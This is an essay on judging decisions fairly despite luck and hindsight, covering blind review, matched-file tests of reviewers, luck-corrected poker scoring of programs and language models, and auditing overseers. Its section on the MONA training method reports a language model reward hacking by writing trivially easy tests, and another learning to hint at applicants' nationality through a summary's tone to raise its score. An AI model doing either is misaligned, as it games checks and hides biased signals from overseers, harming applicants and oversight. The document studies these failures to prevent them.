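In a random sample every decision has the same chance of review, so the share of poor decisions in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the whole organisation. Lucky decisions and near misses also tend to appear in proportion to how often they occur. But a random sample usually includes few of the decisions that matter most. Suppose overseers approve 10,000 database changes in a year, and 100 of these could destroy records permanently. A random sample of 200 approvals will contain two of the dangerous ones on average, and has a 13% chance of containing none.

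The alternative is to sample by stakes, meaning how much could be lost. With the same 200 reviews, the organisation could examine all 100 dangerous approvals and a random 100 of the other 9,900. Suppose reviewers judge 20 of the dangerous approvals and 5 of the ordinary ones to be poor. The raw figure of 25 in 200, or 12.5%, greatly overstates how often overseers go wrong, because dangerous approvals make up half the sample but only 1% of the year's work. Weighting each group by its real size gives:

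(100 × 0.20 + 9,900 × 0.05) / 10,000 = 5.15%

For most organisations, learning a good deal about dangerous approvals is worth knowing slightly less about ordinary ones. Here, the margin of error on the 5% figure for ordinary approvals is about 4 percentage points, compared with about 3 if nearly all 200 reviews had gone to them.

A decision's stakes must be judged beforehand, by what could go wrong. If a manager labels an approval "high stakes" because it ended in lost data, the organisation is again picking failures to review. It can avoid this by using a fixed rule, such as counting any change that can't be undone as high stakes, or by asking the overseer to assign the label at the time of approval.

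Organisations will still have to investigate disasters, if only to repair the damage and warn others. To grade the decision behind a disaster fairly, they can mix its file with those of several similar decisions that ended well and give them all to a reviewer who doesn't know which is which. They should leave these extra failures out when estimating how common poor decisions are.

### Rebuilding the file

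The rebuilt file should contain everything the decision maker had or could reasonably have found, and nothing that arrived later. Records made before the outcome, such as messages, test results and notes, are the most trustworthy. Interviews are less reliable because hindsight also distorts witnesses' memories.

A probability is the most useful thing a decision maker can write down in advance. A physician who notes "8% risk of death, from last year's figures" spares the reviewer from estimating the risk after learning that the patient died. The note should also list the options the physician considered and explain the choice. It takes little time to write, but it is of little use if people write it after the result is known or can edit it later, so the system should record the time of each entry.

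The person who assembles the file will often know the result and may pick out documents that seem to foreshadow it. It is safer to use a cut-off time than judgment, including every document that existed at 10:40 and leaving out anything later. Even a complete file doesn't protect a reviewer who knows the result from bias. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, a study of acute medical care by van Sassen and colleagues, warns that more information may increase hindsight bias, because doctors can search it for signs that confirm the bad outcome, such as an odd heart trace that meant little at the time. The study also mentions an earlier experiment in which physicians found twice as many errors in an ambiguous case when the diagnosis proved wrong, although the reasoning was identical.

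Original documents are also better than summaries written afterwards. The dissertation *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) used four studies to examine how hindsight bias passes from writers to readers. More biased authors wrote more biased texts, and reading a biased article could increase the reader's own bias. Earlier research had found that some Wikipedia articles made a disaster look more foreseeable than their pre-disaster versions did. Wikipedia requires verifiable sources and a neutral tone, but a writer can follow both rules and still choose only sources that point towards the disaster. An incident report could be biased in the same way even if every sentence in it is true.

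Clues to the result can remain after all this. A file may stop abruptly, run to far more pages than usual, or arrive from the legal department. If the reviewer is an AI model, its training data may include the outcome of a public case. The result is most obvious in an organisation that reviews only failures, where anyone who receives a file knows that the decision went badly.

In two further studies, von der Beck found that people who had only a plausible guess about what had happened showed about as much hindsight bias as people who knew for certain. Blacking out the last page of an accident file may therefore achieve little if the reviewer can guess what was on it. Choosing files at random hides the result better, because most of them then come from decisions that ended well.

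An organisation can check whether results are leaking by asking reviewers to guess how each file ended after they have graded it. If half the files in a batch ended badly, reviewers who guess right 90% of the time are almost certainly picking up leaked clues. Accuracy slightly above 50% doesn't prove a leak, because poor decisions end badly more often and a good reviewer can recognise some of them.

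Written questions can reveal the result too. Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* suggests that American hospitals have a screener prepare questions about the process of care for each case, which could keep the reviewer focused on the decision. But a screener who knows that the patient died of a blood clot may ask "Did the doctor consider a clot?", and then the reviewer knows too. The screener should write the questions without knowing the result, or use the same list for every case of that kind.

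### Warnings, alternatives and reasons

Telling reviewers to disregard the result would save organisations the effort of hiding it, if it worked, and many try this. For instance, a summary of Baron and Hershey's experiments for Colorado probation staff advises them to consider what information was available at the time before they give feedback on a decision.

The evidence for such advice is poor. Von der Beck describes a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff in which people showed hindsight bias even after he told them about it and asked them to avoid it. In the trial over the flooded bakery, an extra warning about hindsight made almost no difference, though with about 25 students in each group, the comparison would probably have missed a real drop of 20 percentage points. But van Sassen and colleagues also describe cautioning reviewers as ineffective, and Hugh and Dekker, in *Hindsight bias and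 outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, conclude from a review of the literature that debiasing methods do relatively little. They still recommend teaching lawyers, judges and expert witnesses about the biases. Even if such teaching does not make people fair without a blind review, it might persuade them to accept one.

Asking reviewers how things could have ended differently has more support. Von der Beck cites several experiments in which thinking about other outcomes reduced hindsight bias, apparently because it reminded people how uncertain the situation had been. However, the warning in the flood trial included this exercise and had little effect. A judge's request may be too easy to ignore, and reviewers might benefit more if they have to write the alternatives down.

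Reviewers should not have to list many ways a case could have ended differently, and two or three are probably enough. People treat a result as less likely when they struggle to explain it, so a reviewer who can't easily think of ten ways a patient could have lived may decide that the death was inevitable.

The exercise also corrects only estimates of how likely the result was, so it does little to prevent outcome bias, which affects grades even when graders know the odds.

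Another method is to have reviewers consider the decision maker's reasons before they grade the decision. The experiments by Sezer and colleagues mentioned earlier suggest that this reduces outcome bias. Journals have retracted some other papers by one of the co-authors, the behavioural scientist Francesca Gino. The retractions do not show that these experiments are flawed, but an organisation should not rely on the results until an independent team has repeated the experiments. Stating the reasons first takes almost no effort and is worth doing in any case, since a reviewer can't judge a choice without knowing what it was for.

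Thinking about the process after grading does not seem to reduce outcome bias. Van Sassen and colleagues had supervisors score each trainee, write down what the trainee had done well and badly, and then score the trainee again. The gap in scores between lucky and unlucky trainees stayed the same, even though about 97% of the written comments were about the diagnostic process rather than the outcome. A grade can therefore still depend on luck when the written review attached to it discusses only the decision maker's reasoning.

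Replacing one reviewer with a committee does not help either. According to von der Beck, earlier studies found at least as much hindsight bias in groups as in individuals. If several people review a decision, each should record a grade before they discuss it.

### Outcome-blind review and its critics

In *outcome-blind review*, the reviewer grades the decision before learning the result. This method does not rely on reviewers to resist outcome bias, because the result cannot influence a reviewer who neither knows nor can guess it. In Brownback and Kuhn's game, principals who set the fine before seeing the die could not punish bad luck, and they probably paid more attention to what the agent had done.

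One objection is that the outcome often can't be hidden. Hugh and Dekker note that it is difficult to conceal it from expert witnesses, and a lawsuit is brought because of the injury. An expert could still assess the first half of a file before opening the second, or grade the case in a batch with others. Hiding the outcome is harder in a small clinic, where everybody has already heard what happened, but such a clinic could exchange files with another one.

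Van Sassen and colleagues object to making supervisors give feedback before they learn the result, because a bad ending leads supervisors to give more useful criticism. Supervisors in their study made an average of 2.35 critical points about a trainee after a bad ending and 1.80 after a good one. Critical points were also twice as likely as praise to be specific (88% against 44%), and specific comments are easier to learn from.

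This is a reason to show supervisors the result, but only after they have given a score. Van Sassen and colleagues suggest separating the score from the written feedback. A supervisor could score the trainee blind, then learn the result and write whatever feedback it prompts. A trainee who got a good result by luck would still receive less criticism, despite needing it just as much. Supervisors could reduce this gap by listing the faults they see when they give the score, before they learn the result.

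### Laws against hindsight

Courts have long tried to make people judge decisions without hindsight. *Graham v. Connor* (1989) concerned a diabetic man who hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out again. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car the man was in. Officers handcuffed and injured him before they learned that nothing had happened in the shop. The United States Supreme Court held that juries must judge the use of force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, "rather than with the 20/20 vision of hindsight", so what the officers learned afterwards could not count against them.

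The law of New South Wales takes a similar approach to doctors. As Hugh and Dekker explain, doctors are not negligent if they acted in a way that their peers in Australia widely accepted as competent at the time, unless the court considers the peers' opinion irrational.

Both rules set the right standard, but the jurors applying them still know the result. The judge in the flood trial gave a similar instruction, and students at the trial were still more than twice as likely to fault the city for having no operator as students at the planning meeting were to want one. In a real malpractice case, the expert witnesses who describe what was acceptable at the time will usually know about the injury too. Few cases even reach a judge who could give such an instruction. Hugh and Dekker report that over 90% of claims against Australian doctors are settled or dropped, mostly on the advice of insurers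 and lawyers who know the result.

American courts apply the *business judgment rule* to company directors. They presume that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder can overturn that presumption, the court does not judge whether the decision was wise, so the rule depends less on judges' ability to ignore how the decision turned out.

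Hindsight can still bias a judge who asks whether the directors informed themselves properly, since missing information looks more important after a bad result. The rule also protects directors who gathered the facts and then reasoned badly, so it would not suit an organisation that wants to assess its people's judgment. But such an organisation can copy one feature of the rule by asking about steps that leave a record. For example, the answer to whether an overseer opened the backup log before approving a deletion doesn't depend on what later happened to the data.

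### Showing the result and recording the change

In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) asked groups of doctors in England and Wales to discuss the risks in a case based on an official homicide investigation, without telling them how it ended. Halfway through, each group heard one of three endings: the patient had killed someone, had died by suicide, or had neither come to harm nor harmed anyone.

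The preliminary results come from only ten participants. The doctors did not change the treatment plans they had favoured, but they saw the case differently. Those told of a homicide gave more weight than before to passages about danger to others. Those told that nothing bad had happened thought much better of the original plan. Without a written record of their first opinions, they might not have noticed the change.

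Before learning what happened, a reviewer should write down a grade, the main reasons for it and a rough probability for each of the main possible results. The reviewer may change the grade afterwards, but has to say why. A good reason is a fact that makes this result more likely after a bad decision than after a good one, such as an allergy listed in the patient's chart or a reported backup that never existed. The severity of the result, such as a patient's death or enormous losses, is not enough by itself.

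A reason for lowering a grade is harder to assess when the reviewer points to a fact that was in the file all along, as the doctors did with the passages about danger. The reviewer may have overlooked a real warning the first time, or the fact may look like a warning only because the reviewer now knows the result. A second reviewer who has not heard the result can help settle this. If that person also considers the fact serious, the lower grade should stand.

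An organisation can also check all the changes together. Learning results should move individual grades up and down, but in a random sample it should leave the average where it was. Take the careless and careful physicians again, with a grade of 2 for a careful decision and −2 for a careless one. Before the result, a file that does not show whether the physician made the fitness check deserves an average of 1.6. A death, which follows 8.8% of these decisions, lowers this to 1.27, and a survival raises it to 1.63:

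0.088 × 1.27 + 0.912 × 1.63 ≈ 1.6

The few large drops in grades and the many small rises cancel out. If the average grade falls noticeably once reviewers have seen the results, either they are overreacting to the failures or their blind grades were too generous. If reviewers lower grades after failures but never raise them after successes, they are treating results as evidence only when they are bad.

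### Testing the reviewers with matched files

An organisation can test its review process for outcome bias by giving reviewers files that are identical except for the outcome. Anaesthetists in the United States did this decades ago. Their professional society had been studying insurance claims since 1985 to find out why patients came to harm, and the conclusions depended on reviewers' opinions of the care. The investigators therefore examined whether the reviewers were biased, according to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation.

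Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 of these cases and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They had 112 practising anaesthetists judge the care. The reviewers were about 30% more likely to call it substandard when the injury was severe. Hugh and Dekker add that a severe injury also made reviewers more willing to give a judgment at all. Every patient in these files had come to some harm, so reviewers were responding to how bad the harm was.

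A test of this kind is more useful with three versions of each file: one with a good result, one with a bad result and one with no result. If the grade given with no result is close to the grade given after a good result, reviewers are being too harsh when the result is bad. If it is close to the grade given after a bad result, they are being too lenient when the result is good. Caplan and colleagues compared only different injuries, and van Sassen and colleagues compared only good and bad endings, so neither study can show which grades were wrong.

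The number of reviewers depends on how small a bias the organisation wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed for each version is roughly:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

This gives 24.5 for *d* = 0.8 and 174 for *d* = 0.3. A correction for small samples raises these slightly, to the figures in the table.

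| Effect size d | Reviewers per version | Reviewers for all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 192 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 176 | 528 |

The 2023 replication of the bypass study found effects of 0.77 and 1.10, so 26 reviewers per version should be enough to detect a bias as strong as the general public's. Comparing the good-result or bad-result version with one that omits the result takes more reviewers. If a good result raises grades as much as a bad one lowers them, a total gap of 0.8 splits into two gaps of 0.4, and detecting each takes 100 reviewers per version.

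Few organisations have that many reviewers, but each reviewer can grade more than one case. The Dutch supervisors each read six cases, three with good outcomes and three with bad ones, and different supervisors saw different combinations. Van Sassen and colleagues calculated in advance that this design needed only 52 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A team of ten could test itself with a larger set of cases, but the result would apply only to those ten people.

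No supervisor saw the same case twice. This is essential because a reviewer who is given both versions of a file and recognises it will notice that only the ending has changed, guess what the test is for, and repeat the first grade, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did. Someone who would have failed the unlucky trainee can then appear impartial because they read about the lucky one first. Aiyer and colleagues gave each person only one version, partly to avoid revealing what the study was testing and partly because a real reviewer learns only one ending.

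For the same reason, the test files should look like ordinary work. The Dutch supervisors learned the purpose of the study only after they had finished. An organisation can tell its reviewers that it will sometimes include test files without saying which ones they are, as long as nobody's pay or job depends on a false ending. It should also be careful about declaring its reviewers unbiased, because a test with 26 reviewers per version would detect a bias of *d* = 0.3 less than one time in five.

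## Subtracting luck from the score

A blind review keeps luck out of the grade by hiding the result. A reviewer who knows which chance events affected a case, and how probable each outcome was, can instead look at the result and subtract the luck from it. The method comes mainly from research on computer poker, where luck affects winnings so much that it can take tens of thousands of hands to tell from them who plays better.

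### The correction and why it is fair

The reviewer first needs a *value estimate* *V*, which is a guess at the final result given everything that has happened so far. The luck in a chance event is the estimate after the event minus the average estimate over all the ways the event could have gone, weighted by their probabilities. The corrected score subtracts this luck for every event:

corrected score = result − sum over chance events of [*V*(what happened) − average *V* over what could have happened]

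*Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) gives this formula for any mixture of known and unknown influences on a result.

In Baron and Hershey's roulette story, a man turns down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. His score needs only one correction for luck. The perfect value estimates are $300 after a win and $0 after a loss, which average 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 0 = $240. If he wins, he had $60 of good luck and scores 300 − 60 = 240. If he loses, he had $240 of bad luck and scores 0 + 240 = 240. The sure $200 involves no luck and scores 200, so the gamble scores $40 higher whether he wins or loses. A reviewer who thinks the man badly needed the money can use the same formula but measure results by their usefulness to him instead of in dollars.

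The estimates don't have to be perfect. Suppose the reviewer wrongly puts the value after a loss at $100. The average estimate is then $260, so a winner scores 300 − (300 − 260) = 260 and a loser scores 0 − (100 − 260) = 160. These scores still average $240, but their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is only 1,600, compared with 14,400 for the winnings.

| Estimate after a win | Estimate after a loss | Winner's score | Loser's score | Average score | Variance |
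|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No correction | 300 | 0 | 240 | 14,400 |
| 300 | 0 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| 300 | 100 | 260 | 160 | 240 | 1,600 |
| 0 | 300 | 360 | −240 | 240 | 57,600 |

Because the variance is a ninth as large, a reviewer needs only a ninth as many gambles to reach the same precision. In the last row the estimates are backwards, so the correction makes the scores noisier than the winnings. In this example the noise depends only on the gap between the two estimates, and any gap between $0 and $600 reduces it, so the reviewer needs to know little more than that winning is better than losing.

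The average stays at $240 because the correction always averages zero. If outcome *e* has probability *p*(*e*), the amount subtracted is *V*(*e*) − Σ *p*(*e*′)*V*(*e*′), and its average over all the outcomes is:

Σ *p*(*e*)*V*(*e*) − Σ *p*(*e*′)*V*(*e*′) = 0

The two sums are equal whatever numbers the reviewer chose for *V*. With several chance events, the same argument applies to each one, given everything that came before it. A sum of terms that each average zero also averages zero, so the corrected score is *unbiased*, meaning its average equals the average result. The proof requires that the probabilities be correct and that the reviewer fix the estimates before learning how the event went.

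Therefore, nobody can raise their average score by tailoring their decisions to the reviewer's estimates. Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that perfectly accurate estimates produce the least noisy unbiased score, and that nearly accurate estimates come close to that minimum.

### Grading poker decisions

Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, built a scoring system called DIVAT for two-player Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards, the dealer reveals five shared cards in stages, and the players bet after each stage. In their example, Alfred has an ace and a king, and Betty has a seven and a six. After four shared cards, Alfred has a pair of kings and Betty has nothing. She can win only if the last card is one of the four fours among the 44 unseen cards. It is a four, which completes her straight, and Alfred loses 11 small bets (the basic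 betting unit).

The pot held 14 small bets before that card, so Alfred's average share was 14 × 40/44 = 12.73. The card reduced his share to zero, a drop larger than his loss on the whole hand. DIVAT leaves out such swings and compares the betting in each round with a standard way of playing the same cards. By this measure, Alfred played better than Betty by 1.46 small bets.

An earlier tool from the same research group compared each decision with what the player would have done if every card had been face up. By that standard, Alfred should have given up after the last card, although he could not have known that it had left him with the losing hand. The scores were also biased towards cautious players, who less often reach the last round with a middling hand.

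Billings and Kan showed how misleading winnings can be by pitting a program that always calls against one that always raises. Neither has an advantage over the other. Yet one program appeared to be winning steadily in one match of 100,000 games, and in another match one program won at an enormous rate for 10,000 games. In both matches, the difference between them as measured by DIVAT was close to zero.

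When a strong program played against itself, DIVAT cut the variance by a factor of 6.3, so a match of about 6,000 games could replace one of 40,000. Zinkevich and colleagues tested the method on a match between an expert and a program that the expert knew how to beat. After 500 hands, the winnings were not statistically significant evidence that the expert was better (p = 0.23), but the corrected scores were strong evidence (p < 0.0001).

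In another match, a world-class player known as "thecount" beat a program over 7,030 games, but DIVAT suggests that his real advantage was less than a quarter of what his winnings implied. Before game 3,000 he suffered heavy losses that were almost entirely bad luck, and they led him to stop, reconsider and switch to a more patient style. According to DIVAT, the switch improved his play, but bad luck kept him losing for a while, which made the change look like a mistake.

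A corrected score for one hand is still a poor measure of the player. Billings and Kan point out that Alfred's strong cards were easier to play well than Betty's, and that her bluffs might pay off in later games. The guarantee applies to the average over many hands.

### Correcting for the players' own dice

Good poker players randomise their bluffs, because opponents would learn to read a player who always bluffed with the same cards. This adds luck that correcting for the cards doesn't remove, since a bluff may happen to come when the opponent is weak. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) treats the random choices of any player whose strategy is known as further chance events. If a program bluffs 10% of the time in some position, the evaluator can correct for whether it bluffed this time. AIVAT also averages over the other private cards that such a player could have held while acting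 the same way.

In tests on no-limit hold'em, this lowered the standard deviation by 68%, enough to cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. The reduction matters because even a long match can be inconclusive. In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of two forced opening bets). Professionals consider that a huge margin, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

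AIVAT can change a measured loss into an estimated win. The program Pluribus lost about 7 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against professionals, with a standard error of almost 9. After correction, the result was an estimated win of about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5.

### Language models at the poker table

In 2026 researchers began to use AIVAT on language models. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had each of a range of models play 5,000 hands against a program of superhuman strength. These are the results for four of them, in big blinds per 100 hands:

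| Model | Actual winnings | Corrected score | Standard error of corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (extra high reasoning) | 29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.3 (extra high reasoning) | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |

GPT-5.4 played a losing game but was very lucky. On its winnings alone it would look like one of the best players in the world, since strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Half of the 47-point correction came from averaging over the cards its opponent could have held, 10 points came from the deal, and 14 came from the opponent's random choices. GPT-5.3 had the worst winnings of the four models and the best corrected score, but the corrected scores are too close together to rank the models reliably.

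The correction also saves money. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), which describes a system for playing poker with language models, 5,000 corrected hands give as precise a score as about 150,000 uncorrected ones. Running a leading model costs $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, so the shorter match costs $350 to $1,500, while the longer one would cost $10,500 to $45,000.

Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, found that AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54, with a range from 24 to 86, across 71,439 hands played by 15 language-model agents. Provost and colleagues put the saving in the number of hands needed at only a factor of ten. The saving depends on who is playing and how good the value estimates are, so an evaluator should measure it instead of using a figure from another study.

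Li and colleagues also wanted evaluators to be able to stop as soon as they had enough evidence. In their simulation, evaluators who used ordinary statistics, kept checking and stopped at the first favourable result wrongly declared a difference 61% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore combined AIVAT with margins of error designed to stay valid however often evaluators check. Reaching a margin of one big blind per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands with uncorrected scores as with corrected ones.

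That figure overstates the method's benefit. A margin of one big blind per hand, or 100 per 100 hands, is far too wide to separate the models in the table. The margins used to calculate the figure are also approximate, and with corrected scores they gave false positives about 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With a stricter kind of margin, uncorrected scores needed only about 1.4 times as many hands as corrected scores.

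### Giving an action its share of the credit

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by making actions more likely when they lead to high rewards. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes a girl called Alice who joins a football game with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the teams looked even beforehand, simple training credits each of Alice's actions with 1, including her mistakes.

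Their solution is to compare the result with the one expected given Megan's skill, which nobody knew until the game was under way. If a team with Megan wins 90% of the time, its expected result is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so Alice's actions score only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for a win and −1 − 0.8 = −1.8 for a loss.

Such a comparison may use facts from after the action, but only if they carry no information about which action the agent took. Megan's skill qualifies because Alice had no influence on it. If Alice made a perfect pass that put Megan in front of the goal, that pass does not qualify, because including it would take away credit Alice earned. Mesnard and colleagues prove that when the facts meet this condition, the training signal is still right on average, and that the estimate of how much better or worse things went than expected is no noisier than before.

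Unlike the poker methods, this one doesn't need known odds, because the agent learns from experience what to expect. But the agent must also learn which facts meet the condition, and if it gets that wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) takes a related approach, dividing an agent's total reward into a part its actions caused and a part outside its control.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests its method on a task designed to separate luck from the effect of an action. An early choice leads to one of two branches, each 100 steps long. The last action determines the reward on one branch, while a coin flip near the start determines it on the other. The method correctly gave the last action no credit on the coin-flip branch. An older method that also used hindsight failed because the agent observes the same thing at the end of both branches.

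### Expected goals

Football analysts use a looser version of the correction. *Expected goals* gives each shot a probability of scoring, based on how often similar shots went in, and adds up the probabilities. A team that takes ten shots with a 10% chance each has 1.0 expected goals, even if it scores three. The correction formula gives the same answer if a goal is worth 1 and a miss 0, since 3 − (3 − 1) = 1.

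Unlike a deck of cards, a shot has no known odds. Suppose a fine striker converts 15% of shots that an average player would convert 10% of the time. Over 100 shots, the striker will score about 15 goals but have only 10 expected goals. The method treats the extra five as luck when they are due to skill, and recording more shots will not correct this error. Expected goals also ignores attacks that end without a shot, and it doesn't remove the luck involved in creating shots. It is useful for spotting a team whose results are unlikely to last, but it isn't guaranteed to be right on average.

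### Where the correction fails

Wrong probabilities do more damage than wrong value estimates. In the bypass example, a successful operation adds 15 years of life and a death adds none. If the assumed risk of death is 8%, the corrected score is 13.8 years for every patient, whether the patient lived or died. If the true risk is 16%, patients gain only 12.6 years on average, but the corrected score is still 13.8. A hospital that looked only at corrected scores would never notice that its patients were dying at twice the expected rate. The correction removes noise, which would shrink as cases accumulate, but introduces an error that does not shrink. Reviewers should therefore keep the raw results and check from time to time that their average agrees with the average corrected score.

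Chance events that nobody recorded are less harmful, provided the gaps have nothing to do with how the events turned out. The luck stays in the score as noise, but the average is still right. For this reason, DIVAT needs a complete log, including the cards that players folded without showing. The average becomes wrong when people record bad luck more carefully than good luck. If a reviewer corrects the score of a gambler who loses but lets a winner keep the full $300, the average becomes 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 240 = $288, and the gamble looks $48 better than it is. An organisation will overrate its decisions in the same way if its incident reports mention the server failure that ruined a project but never the lucky timing that saved one. Li and colleagues therefore require the evaluator to decide whether to correct for an event before seeing how it turns out.

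Most work by AI agents has both problems. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out that an agent's result can vary with randomness in the model's text generation and perhaps also with its tools' responses and delays. Scores differed by up to 24.9 percentage points depending on whether a task counted as solved when at least one of several attempts succeeded or only when all of them did. Nobody knows the odds that a particular website will time out, so the evaluator usually has to repeat the task many times and average the results.

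Testers who build the environment can set the odds. The test environment in *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) includes deliberate faults, such as a database change that succeeds but is reported as a timeout. It also reverses the recorded outcome of about 10% of test runs at random. Every version of the agent gets the same random seeds, so all versions face the same luck. Similarly, in duplicate bridge, several pairs of players play the same deals. But shared luck does not always help. In a small worked example of training, giving eight attempts the same luck more than doubled the noise in what the agent learned.

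An opponent's choice can also look like chance. If Betty folds a winning hand, Alfred may have been lucky, or he may have bet in a way that frightened her. AIVAT does not correct for the choices of a player whose strategy is unknown, which keeps the score unbiased but noisier. Guessing at Betty's odds of folding could take away credit that Alfred deserves. Similarly, if an overseer's approval ended well because a colleague stepped in, that was luck if the colleague happened to be passing, but not if the overseer had asked for a second check.

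The easiest way to abuse the method is to choose the value estimates after seeing the result. Suppose a reviewer wants the roulette gamble to look worse than the sure $200. If the man wins, the reviewer can use estimates of $600 after a win and $0 after a loss, which give a score of 180. If he loses, estimates of $300 and $100 give 160. Either pair would have been fair if the reviewer had fixed it in advance, but switching between them puts the score below 200 whether the man wins or loses.

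Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, did this on a large scale with the Pluribus hands. They fitted the value estimates to the same hands they were grading, and could make it appear, with overwhelming statistical confidence, that every player had won or that every player had lost. An evaluator can also get false results this way without intending to cheat. When they chose the estimates only to make the scores as stable as possible, all 14 players appeared to win at about 20 times a rate that poker players call immense. That is impossible, because one player's winnings are another's losses.

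Kim and Sandholm conclude that evaluators must fix the estimates before they see the data. Evaluators can still update the estimates between hands, since Li and colleagues show that the score stays unbiased if the estimates for each hand draw only on earlier hands. However, estimates based on too little data can be worse than none. When Kim and Sandholm trained one set of estimates on small samples of other hands, the standard error rose from 88 to 99 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Giving less weight to the hands with the least certain estimates reduced it to 75, at the risk of a small bias.

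## Auditing the people who oversee

A value estimate is fair only if the evaluator makes it before the result is known. Overseers always do this, because they approve or score an action before it has a result. Someone else may later judge the approval, often because the action went wrong. An overseer who allowed a database change with a known 5% risk can then be judged as unfairly as the physician who accepted an 8% risk. But overseers also refuse actions, and a refused action has no result to judge.

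### Approval as a forecast

MONA, the training method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed, relies on the overseer's forecasts. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. If *r*ᵢ is the reward at step *i*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, the training tries to increase

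*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA drops every term after the first and puts a forecast in their place:

1. The agent takes an action, such as writing tests for a program.
2. The overseer looks at the situation and the action, and estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.
3. This estimate, plus any reward the agent earns immediately, is the action's entire reward.
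4. The agent moves on, and nothing that happens later changes the reward for the earlier step.

The training method MONA is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, which is earning a high reward by doing something the designers would not want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but very easy, because easy tests led to more reward at the coding step. Under MONA, the model was not rewarded at the test-writing step for making the coding step easier. It earned less reward than the ordinarily trained model, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

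The forecasts can be fairly rough. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the forecasts in a simple grid world where an agent had to push a block into a hole. The agent became less reliable, but even with large errors it could perform well without reward hacking if they let it look some steps ahead.

Another experiment showed why the forecasts must not depend on what the action led to. A model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary. Using nationality would have improved its score. When a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the score for that decision served as the approval for the summary, the model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for applicants of one nationality.

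One drawback of the method is that an overseer will not approve a brilliant action that looks like a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37 from the Go program AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, a move that baffled top players until they saw how the game developed. They presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

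### How an audit can undo the forecast

MONA also keeps much of the later luck out of an agent's training, although that was not its purpose. The reward for writing a good set of tests is the same whether or not a server crashes an hour later. But the overseer's employer may want to check the overseer's forecasts, and if it checks each one against its own result, luck affects the training again through the overseer. This is an inference from how the method works, since Farquhar and colleagues did not study such audits.

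Suppose an approved action has a 95% chance of gaining 1 unit of value and a 5% chance of losing 10. Its average value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so an overseer who forecasts 0.45 is exactly right. But the forecast looks 0.55 too low after a success and 10.45 too high after a failure. If the overseer corrects each forecast by a tenth of the apparent error, a single failure will lower it from 0.45 to about −0.6, and the overseer will refuse the next identical action. The overseer then stops getting the results that could correct the mistake.

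Checking many forecasts together solves the problem of luck, but if the agent can influence how people measure results, an overseer who learns to predict those measurements may end up approving reward hacks. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where the overseer asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden hint about nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well. An audit should therefore compare forecasts with results that the agent could not manipulate, such as those from the separate set of tests in the programming experiment.

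### Approvals leave results and refusals do not

Suppose two overseers receive the same 200 proposals, all of the kind worth 0.45. One approves everything, which gains 90 units on average and produces 10 failures. The other refuses half of them at random, which gains 45 units and produces 5 failures. An auditor who counts failures will prefer the second overseer, even though that overseer gained half as much.

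More data will not correct this. Both overseers saw the same proposals and one approved them all, so that overseer's record includes every failure on the other's. The count can never favour the overseer who approved more. Dividing failures by approvals doesn't help, since both have a failure rate of 5%. Adding up gains and losses usually gives the right answer. The overseer who approved everything will have the lower total only if at least 10 of the 100 proposals the other refused turn out badly, which happens about 3% of the time. But somebody has to record the gains, and organisations tend to write reports about lost data, not about the many changes that saved an hour's work.

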